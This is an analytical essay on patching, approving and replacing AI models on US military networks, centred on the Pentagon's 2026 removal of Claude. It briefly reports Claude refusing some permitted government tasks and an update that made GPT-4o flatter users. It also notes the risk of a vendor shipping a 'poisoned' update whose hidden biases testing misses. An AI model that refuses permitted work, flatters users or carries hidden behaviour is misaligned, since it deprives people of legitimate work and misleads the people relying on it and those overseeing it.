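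In a lawsuit over the Pentagon's March 2026 order to remove Claude, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how such models reach military networks (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). According to the court, Anthropic hands each model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and after that it cannot read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To correct a model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it, whereas the maker of ordinary software could change a few lines of code. This account rests on a declaration by an Anthropic executive, which the government did not rebut.

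### The route of a safety patch

Someone first has to notice the fault. The vendor may find it in its own tests or hear about it from another customer. If it shows up only in secret field reports, a planner has to spot the missing figures and describe them to vendor staff with security clearances, or invent an unclassified report that produces the same error.

The vendor then trains and tests a corrected version. It may have a faster remedy for commercial customers. Anthropic, for example, runs separate safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes block it while Claude is working. On Claude Gov, its model for national security users, the equivalent safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes the Claude Gov models as custom models for those customers alone, so a correction to the commercial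 Claude may need separate work before it reaches Claude Gov.

Next, the new version has to get onto a network with no ordinary internet connection. Staff check that the files are the ones the vendor sent and contain no malicious code, and the cloud provider loads them onto its classified servers. Security reviewers then decide whether the change affects the risk that the authorizing official accepted. This review can be short if the new version runs on the same servers with the same permissions, but it takes longer if the version needs new supporting software or can act on its own in ways the old one could not.

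Testing the model's behaviour is a separate job. Before operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The command using the summary tool would also have to rerun its own prompts and workflows, such as the morning briefing. If the results are acceptable, the authorizing official approves the version and the office releases it, ideally to a few users first.

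A source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping models is simple. But Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Neither gave figures for a model update, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any.

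Formal status affects each step differently.

| Step | What formal status can pay for | What can slow the step in a large programme |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Staff who collect errors and report them | Reports from many sites, in different forms |
| Training a new version | A contract that obliges the vendor to correct faults | A custom government model that needs its own correction |
| Transfer | A regular route onto each network | More networks to reach |
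| Security review | Permanent security staff | More connected systems to consider |
| Retesting | Archived test cases and people to check the answers | More prompts and workflows to rerun |
| Approval and release | A named official and a support team | More commands that object to an interruption |

The delays in the last column come mainly from wide use, and would occur even if the programme had no budget line of its own. A trial with one command and twenty prompts is quick to retest, but it may have no one assigned to do it. This supports the earlier suspicion that permanent status helps with patches, provided the programme funds testing as well as access.

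### Approving the process instead of each release

The Pentagon is trying to shorten the security review and approval through continuous authorization. The authorizing official approves a team's way of building and monitoring software, and the team can then release changes without seeking a new decision each time. A 2022 Pentagon policy requires the team to monitor its security controls constantly, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and use an approved process for developing secure software.

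The arrangement suits ordinary programs because engineers can compare two versions line by line and run automatic tests on the parts that changed, but nobody can read the difference between two sets of model weights that way.

Continuous authorization of a model therefore requires continuous tests of its behaviour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making benchmarking a standard part of defence testing. In benchmarking, testers give different models the same tasks and score them the same way. For the summary tool, this could mean running every candidate version overnight on the same archive of field reports. However, shared benchmarks would not cover each command's own prompts, and somebody would have to keep the archive up to date.

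### A correction can change everything else

A patch to ordinary software sometimes has side effects, but it leaves most of the program unchanged. A language model uses the same weights for nearly everything it writes, so training it to include casualty figures may also make its summaries longer, change how it spells place names or make it more cautious about uncertain reports.

A new version of a model can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases the old version got right. Suppose the old version summarises 90 of 100 test reports correctly and the new one 93. The new version might have corrected eight of the old errors and made five new ones. Researchers call those five new errors negative flips. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple reduced negative flips between two generations of Meta's Llama models by training for compatibility with the earlier version. The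 reduction was at most 40 percent, so most of the flips remained even in the best case.

An update can also break a workflow without making the model less capable. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the later version added formatting marks around the code. A person would have ignored the marks, but software that expected plain code would have failed. Both versions are now very old, but any program that reads a model's output still depends on how that output is formatted.

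The risk that an update breaks a workflow grows with the number of users. If each of a hundred commands has one workflow with a 1 percent chance of breaking, and the breakages are independent, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Staff may also miss errors that the update introduces. Kahn worries that people who have learned Claude's typical mistakes will keep checking for those while a different model makes others. The same could happen after an update, particularly if nobody tells the staff about it.

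On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

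### Fixed and rolling versions

ChatGPT's users had a rolling version, which let the vendor change the model without changing its name. The faulty April update reached all of them within days, and so did the repair. A customer with a fixed version keeps the same weights until it chooses to move. Such a customer would have avoided the April update, but has to arrange every later correction itself. Models on classified networks are fixed because the vendor cannot change them remotely.

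A fixed version of a model reached over the internet can still give worse answers if the software that runs it has faults. In August and early September 2025, three such faults made Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not changed the models. According to Anthropic, one fault sent requests to wrongly configured servers and affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, and its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to users' conversations, slowed the diagnosis. On a secret network the vendor would have no access to conversations, so government staff would have to notice a fault like this.

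The safest arrangement for the summary tool is probably a fixed version of the model, with a quick way to return to the previous one. The office could keep the old version installed and approved for a few months after each update. If the new version caused problems, staff could switch back without repeating the transfer, review and approval. The office would still need the vendor's permission to keep using the old version, and spare computing capacity to hold it.

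### When approval uses up a version's life

Vendors retire old models to free computing capacity for newer ones, which puts a deadline on the approval process. Suppose approval takes nine months and the vendor retires each version 18 months after release. An office that begins its review on the day of release gets

18 − 9 = 9 months

of use, half of the version's life. If it discovers a dangerous fault in month ten and the vendor supplies a correction the same day, another nine-month approval would end in month 19. The corrected version would arrive a month after the faulty one had gone.

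An office that can review only one version at a time may also be left without any approved model. Say the vendor releases version A in month 0, B in month 6, C in month 12 and D in month 18. The office approves A in month 9 and immediately starts reviewing B. It approves B in month 18, just as A retires. B retires in month 24, but a review of C or D that starts in month 18 does not end until month 27, so the office has no model it may use for three months. Permanent funding could help prevent this gap by paying for a second review team, which could start on C in month 12 and approve it in month 21.

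Actual terms can allow less time than this. Anthropic's public policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In 2025 Amazon promised to keep each model on Bedrock, its service offering models from several companies, for at least 12 months after launch and to give at least six months' notice before removing it. If an office needed nine months to approve a new model and began looking for one only after receiving notice, it would be three months late under Amazon's minimum notice and about seven months late under Anthropic's.

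Government customers may have better protection, depending on their contracts. Anthropic did not release Claude Gov publicly, so the 60-day promise does not clearly cover it, but the company has no technical means of switching off a copy on a military network. The cloud provider could still remove the model to make room for a newer one, and the licence could expire. The technology would allow a vendor to support an old model for longer for a fee, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

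OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how easily a vendor can reverse a model's retirement. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model and complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, who kept it for about six more months. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface at that point. A military command would have more bargaining power than an individual subscriber, but two weeks' notice would not help it unless a successor had already been approved.

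### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Department of War (2026) set out to make approvals much faster in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models are in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for models. In the invented case, meeting this deadline would raise the useful life of a version from nine months to about 17.

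Hegseth listed security approvals, testing and certification among the "blockers" officials should remove. He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also called for offices to accept each other's security approvals more readily, and told programme managers to demand systems whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help.

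The department does not appear to have published how often it meets the target. Officials may know, because Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment in seven leading AI projects. The target was ambitious for classified networks. According to Scientific American, no AI company had met the Pentagon's requirements for classified use until late 2024, when Anthropic did. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

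A process that can deliver a new model within 30 days could also deliver a safety patch that quickly, which would be a large improvement on nine months. But the 30 days run from public release, so the target does not cover corrections to a model made only for the government. The process may also save time by cutting the wrong step. Accepting an earlier security test avoids repeated work, but skipping the command's own tests lets faults through sooner. Hegseth explicitly accepted this trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

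Some delay before updating is useful because other customers find faults first. The flattery in GPT-4o became obvious within three days, so an office that waited a week would have avoided it. Waiting nine months adds little protection against faults of that kind and leaves known faults in the old model in place for much longer. Public use will not reveal rare faults, or ones that appear only in military work, however long the office waits.

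### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reduces repeated reviews in a different way. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device. For example, the manufacturer of an AI tool that reads scans can submit a plan for future changes together with the tool. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

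In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices for a change plan with three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol that sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and what results a new version must achieve. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and a version that fails the tests should not go to patients.

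An authorizing official could similarly approve in advance any corrected version of the summary tool that runs on the same servers with the same permissions, matches the old version on archived reports and omits casualty figures less often. The plan would name the people who check the results and require them to keep the previous version ready. Most of the argument about what counts as good enough would then happen before the emergency. With an archive of labelled reports, the tests might take only days.

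Approving changes in advance works better for a patch than for a new generation of models. An FDA plan depends on the manufacturer knowing what it will change, and the device keeps a defined medical purpose. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit, and its next generation may have abilities that nobody listed in the plan. The office using the summary tool also does not control the model's training, so its plan can only specify the tests a new version must pass. It has to reject an update that fails them, even if the version it already uses is close to retirement.

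### Who should control updates?

A vendor that can change a model can repair it, but can also make it refuse work the customer wants done. Both happened at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

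On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that this influence can be a national security risk. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Anthropic had refused to drop contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The majority noted that the company also trains restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.

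The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority read those verbs broadly, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On this reading, the vendor's motives do not matter, and the majority did not question Anthropic's motives.

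Anthropic's main technical defence was that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had raised this at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI in three months would be "totally different" from the AI of that day. He has a point, because a fixed version protects the user from the vendor only until the user needs a new one.

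The government's supporters add that a commander has to know in advance what a tool will do. The America First Policy Institute backed the Pentagon in court, and its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court majority was also troubled by the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

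Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic a month earlier, under an older law about sabotage by an "adversary". The government first told her that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin replied that many defence software vendors could hide unwanted functions in an update. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and she found nothing in its records to explain why those tests would miss hidden biases. The appeals court did not dispute her reading of the older law, so both rulings can stand.

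Testing protects better against mistakes than against a vendor that intends to deceive, because a test reveals only the behaviour its prompts bring out. But this weakness applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque models. Anthropic differed in its contract terms. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the majority itself called the core of the dispute contractual. Removing Anthropic therefore settled a disagreement about permitted uses, but the Pentagon's next vendor will have the same technical influence over its own updates.

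The broad reading could discourage some safety patches. Vendors often correct a dangerous model by training it to refuse certain requests, which means controlling the product so that it declines to perform a function. A patch would not automatically lead to exclusion, because the defence secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Still, a vendor that fears the label might ask permission before adding a refusal, or leave it out of the government's version. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive subversion, not the open enforcement of contract terms. She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

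On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in November. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

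The Pentagon could depend less on vendors' goodwill by learning to make the changes itself. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) argues that the department needs intellectual property rights that let it modify and upgrade military AI with or without the contractor. It would also need the weights, suitable data, computing power and people who know how to retrain a large model safely. A leading AI company has strong commercial reasons not to hand over its weights on those terms. Until it does, the vendor must write each correction and the government must install it, so either can delay a repair.

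## Replacing a model in use: the removal of Claude from US military systems

An office that distrusts its vendor's updates can change vendors, as the Pentagon did across its classified systems in 2026. It ordered its offices and contractors to remove Claude but kept the Palantir platform through which many of them used the model. The lock-in argument assumes that permanent status also protects a particular vendor and model, and that entrenchment hinders replacement. The removal is the best-documented test of both premises.

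### The dispute and the order

The military mainly used Claude to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns in them and summarise the results, according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The imagined summary tool does much the same on a smaller scale. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked like a chatbot on top of existing software, in a few tightly controlled parts of the classified networks, and could not fire a weapon.

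The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. They also said that a vendor restricting lawful use of a critical tool would insert itself into the chain of command and put troops at risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

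Sources date the Pentagon's decision differently because it came in stages. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Shortly afterwards, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said publicly on 5 March that it had informed the company's leaders. CBS News gives that day as the date of the designation. The legal designation therefore dates from 3 March, but the military's six months to remove Claude ran from the 27 February announcement.

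Those six months would have ended on 27 August. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, turned the announcement into an order on 6 March and allowed 180 days, until 2 September. On 2 April she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo left out her earlier statement that Anthropic was an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

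Davies told officials to start with the systems behind critical missions, such as nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify by the deadline that they had complied. Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and the office requesting one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many exemptions Davies approved.

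### Forecasts and outcome

A defence official admitted that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Estimates of how long it would take ranged from minutes to 18 months, largely because people had different tasks in mind. Scientific American estimated that swapping one installed model for another would take minutes. In a Reuters story published by Air Force Times, one contractor said that recertifying the systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, thought that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

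| Forecast or limit | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Exchanging the installed model | No published timing |
| Months | Recertifying systems that ran on Claude | Maven had changed models "months" before 10 September, according to the official in charge |
| Six months | Removing Claude everywhere | Just over seven months |
| 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system in place of an old one | The removal ended sooner, perhaps without new systems for every task |

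On 10 September Emil Michael, the undersecretary who oversees Maven, told reporters that the change was "about 90%" complete. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved to different models months earlier, and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to a South Korean news story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

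That was 220 days after the announcement, 39 days after Hegseth's deadline and 33 days after Davies's first deadline, but only six days after her second. The South Korean story gives a delay of about two months, which matches none of these figures. The last office may have stopped using Claude some days before the BBC's report.

Michael did not say what the 90 percent was a share of. If he meant users, one large platform could account for most of it while dozens of small systems still ran on Claude. If he meant systems, the remaining tenth could have included some of the busiest. At the average pace of the first 195 days, the last tenth would have taken another 22 days, until 2 October. So the final systems do not seem to have delayed the removal for long, although officials may have dealt with the hardest cases by granting exemptions or dropping the work.

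The date of Maven's change is uncertain. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Maven could have switched around then, which would still fit Michael's description. The South Korean story attributes the late finish to Claude's presence in several systems. It mentions that the military had used Claude in Maven but gives no date for its removal. Michael had also led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as quick and easy.

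Saunders's estimate may still be right, because it was for certifying a whole new system, and the Pentagon mostly put a new model into systems it already had. An office could also comply by removing Claude and doing the work by hand, without waiting for a replacement to pass review.

The seven months also do not show how much time the technical work required. Offices with a September deadline had little reason to finish early, especially if they liked Claude. Maven's earlier change suggests that a well-funded team could move faster when the work was a priority.

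### Where the time went

A large part of the delay was administrative. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, 49 days after Davies's second memo, although the order was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, another 49 days later. By then 98 of the 180 days allowed, more than half, had passed. The contractors had until 1 August to report where they used Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. Some contractors had heard from the laboratory earlier, and other parts of the military may have moved faster.

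The contractors then had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor can use an application without knowing that it sends requests to Claude. Turner pointed out that companies would also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

It was not always clear what contractors had to remove. Hegseth had at first barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told the court in California that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, though the Pentagon could forbid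 this separately. But the Air Force laboratory told its contractors to remove all of Anthropic's products and services from their systems. Under the narrower ban, a company clearly could not use Claude to analyse field reports for the Army and clearly could use it to answer civilian customers' questions, but it might have needed legal advice on whether its programmers could use it.

Replacing the model also meant rebuilding what people had made with it. Two people told Reuters that Maven included prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of the two said that Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of its software. Workflows that send requests to Claude stop working when it is removed, though ordinary code written with its help keeps running. The Pentagon's developers had also lost Claude Code, which many of them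 would have used for the rewriting.

Some developers told Reuters that a change of model would mean losing the agents they had built to search through large amounts of data. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. These agents did much more than the chatbot that Kahn described, so the amount of rebuilding probably varied a great deal between offices. A team with a dozen agents would have to rewrite and retest each one, while an analyst who only typed in questions could switch to another chatbot.

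Signing a contract with a new vendor was the quickest step. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. More than three months later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI and its rivals. Security reviews of a new model could not begin in earnest until the department had chosen where to use it.

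Staff also had to learn how the new models fail. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine, and expected it to rise slightly in the first months after the change. She thought the heaviest users would be most exposed, since they had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best. For example, if Claude made 20 mistakes in every 1,000 summaries and experienced staff caught 80 percent of them, four would reach the commander. If a more accurate model made 15 mistakes but staff caught only 60 percent at first, six would reach the commander until staff learned where to look.

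### Staff who waited

Many of the people who had to remove Claude did not want to. An IT contractor told Reuters that the department's career technology staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". One official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it, but a Pentagon technologist described colleagues who were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement.

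Waiting could be a sensible choice for an individual office. Suppose that rebuilding its workflows would cost $1 million if it started at once, or $1.3 million if it waited and had to rush. If the office saw a 40 percent chance that a court or a settlement would restore Claude in the meantime, waiting would cost it on average

0.6 × $1.3 million = $0.78 million,

which is $220,000 less than starting immediately. Contractors faced a similar decision. Reuters reported that they were weighing a quick move to another vendor against a removal that they could easily reverse.

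Their hopes had some basis. Breaking Defense noted in July that if Anthropic won in court, a judge could make agencies and contractors undo much of the work. Anthropic won in California in late August. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not entirely agree about the company. But the ban remained in force under a second law, because the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it while considering the case. The judges gave weight to the ongoing war and saw the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial.

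If the model were dangerous, the $0.78 million would leave out the harm to people outside the office. Staff might be less willing to wait if they knew of a defect, but they might doubt a rare one they had never seen in their own work.

### What users thought of the substitutes

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. The contractor who spoke to Reuters considered Claude the best and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both claims about Grok could be true, but neither Michael nor the contractor cited a controlled comparison.

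Michael's remark also compares newer models with an older one. The military had fixed versions of Claude, so anyone who used one in early 2026 and a new ChatGPT in September would probably have noticed an improvement, whichever company was ahead. When models improve within months, a replacement may be better simply because it is newer, which helps explain why a forced switch can leave users satisfied even if they had good reason to resist it.

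Some work got worse, at least for a time. An official told Reuters that staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. In September another official told Vincent that Claude, which the official pays for privately and uses at home, could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of that difference seems to come from the platform. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Replacing the model behind the portal would not fix either problem. The portal had just gained two more models, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

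A third official had told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The rule did not require a particular model. An organisation with rules like this comes to depend on having some AI model available, even if it can change vendors easily.

Replacing Claude may not have freed the Pentagon from vendors' restrictions. Scientific American reported that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms but, after criticism from its staff and the public, added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

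### The model left and the platform stayed

Davies's first memo reached senior leaders on Monday 9 March, the day Feinberg signed the order to make Maven a program of record. The Pentagon was therefore starting to remove the platform's best-known model just as it began making the platform permanent. The third premise fails for the model but has so far held for the platform. Claude had strong support among its users, was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the classified networks, and was supporting operations in a war, but the Pentagon still moved to remove it once the president and the defence secretary had decided against Anthropic.

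Maven's users could keep most of what surrounded the model, including the map, the data connections and their accounts. Palantir did much of the work of changing models for them. Palantir had used Claude in its most sensitive military work, so Axios expected the company to need a deal with one of Anthropic's competitors. The change may even have strengthened Palantir's position, since Maven's users need its help each time they change models.

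The case is a better test of everyday dependence than of formal status. Maven had not yet become a program of record when the removal began, and Claude never had its own budget line. Claude had also been on the classified networks for only about 15 months. A model in use for ten years might have been much harder to remove, because more software would have relied on how it worked and fewer people would have remembered how to manage without it. But few vendors keep a single model available for that long, so such deep dependence is more likely to form around a vendor's series of models.

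The evidence partly supports the fourth premise. Dependence on Claude made the replacement slower, more expensive and unpopular, but the military finished it in months, whereas the same kind of task has taken the IRS decades. If Michael's account is accurate, Maven, one of the most heavily used systems, changed models well before the last of the others. That fits the earlier suspicion that large, permanent programmes are better at some kinds of change. The smaller offices and contractors may have been slower because nobody there had the job of replacing a model.

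### What an urgent safety withdrawal would have needed

The Pentagon removed Claude over a dispute about contract terms, not because it had found a defect. It could therefore keep using the model while it prepared replacements, and did so during the war against Iran. In the first of the memos, Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", which is hard to reconcile with months of continued use in combat. Officials may have believed that the risk would grow over time, or that a sudden withdrawal would be more dangerous than a slow one.

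If the model had a real defect, the same timetable could do great harm. Suppose a faulty model causes one serious error a day when every office uses it, and the offices stop using it at an even rate over 220 days. Use would average half its original level over that period, so the model would cause about 110 errors. If every office stopped after three days, it would cause three. Whether the faster stop is worthwhile also depends on how much harm doing without the model would cause.

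The Pentagon might well have acted faster if it had thought Claude was dangerous, so an emergency removal could take less than 220 days. But the conditions were also unusually favourable to a quick removal. The order came from the president and the defence secretary, and the platform did not have to change. Large rivals were ready to supply models, and *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and combatant commanders were soon calling smaller ones too. Even Anthropic wanted an orderly handover, and Amodei said it was a priority not to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations.

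The Pentagon also had no ready list of the places where Claude ran. The Air Force laboratory's contractors had until 1 August, 155 days after Hegseth's announcement, to report their use of Anthropic's products. That is too long to wait for a list during a recall, so the government would need to keep one up to date from the day each model arrives.

Somebody would also need to be able to stop the model directly, which Anthropic could not do on military networks. An order that took 98 days to reach contractors would be useless in an emergency. A platform owner could block requests to a model for every user at once, if the government had arranged this in advance and authorized a named official to order it. The block would not affect copies running outside the platform.

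An immediate stop in March 2026 would have left offices without any approved language model on the classified networks. Staff would have had to return to manual methods in the middle of a war, and some offices no longer had enough people to do so. Michael later called the reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. An office could prepare for such a stop by occasionally practising the manual method, at least for tasks it cannot suspend.

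A second model is of little use if it has the same fault. Suppose the summary tool omits casualty figures because field reports put them in an annex. Another company's model might overlook the annex too, so the office would have to test the substitute on those reports before relying on it. The Pentagon did not face this problem with Claude, because it objected to Anthropic's terms, which no longer applied once it dropped the company.

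Exemptions would also be harder to handle in an emergency. Davies was willing to consider them for critical work with no alternative. If she applied the same rule to a dangerous model, the model could stay in use for some of the military's most important work, where its errors might do the most damage. An exempted office could have a person check every answer against the original reports until a substitute was ready, but this might take as long as doing the work by hand.

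## How long harmful automated systems stayed in use

The Pentagon removed Claude over contract terms and could give its offices seven months to do so. Some governments have had a more urgent reason to act, because their automated systems were wrongly accusing people of theft or fraud, but they often kept the systems running for years after the first warnings.

An agency can stop the use that harms people and keep the rest of the system. It retires the system only when nobody uses it any more. In 2013, Britain's Post Office stopped prosecuting people on evidence from its Horizon accounting software, but its branches still use Horizon.

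| System | Launch | First documented warning | Official finding | Harmful function ended | System retired | Warning to end of function | Number affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, UK | September 1999 | 1999, inside the vendor | December 2019 | Autumn 2013 (Post Office prosecutions) | Still in use | About 14 years | At least 11,785 people compensated |
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | November 2019 | 2020 | About 5 years | About 433,000 people |
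| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | April 2015, in a federal lawsuit | 2016 | August 2015 | Still in use in 2022 | 4 months | About 40,000 people |
| MyCity chatbot, New York | October 2023 | March 2024, in the press | None before the decision to close it | Early 2026 | Early 2026 | About 22 months | Unknown |
| Exam grading, England | 13 August 2020 | July 2020, from a committee of MPs | None before the reversal | 17 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | About 5 weeks | About 280,000 A-level grades |

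The delays are only roughly comparable, because a memo that a few officials read is a weaker warning than a front-page story. From launch, the harmful function stayed in use for 14 years in Horizon, four years and four months in Robodebt, 22 months in MiDAS, about 27 months in MyCity and four days in the exam algorithm.

### Horizon

Horizon records the sales and cash of every Post Office branch. Most branches are small businesses run by postmasters, and the Post Office held them liable under their contracts for missing money. When a bug made Horizon overstate the cash a branch should have had, the postmaster had to make up a loss that had never happened, and might be charged with theft or false accounting.

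The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the vendor, Fujitsu, knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had it. The Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" throughout the life of the first version, which lasted until 2010. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. The Post Office had paid over £1.03 billion to 11,785 claimants by May 2026 (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Post Office relating to the Committee's report*, 2026), and total redress had passed £1.7 billion by October (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*, 2026).

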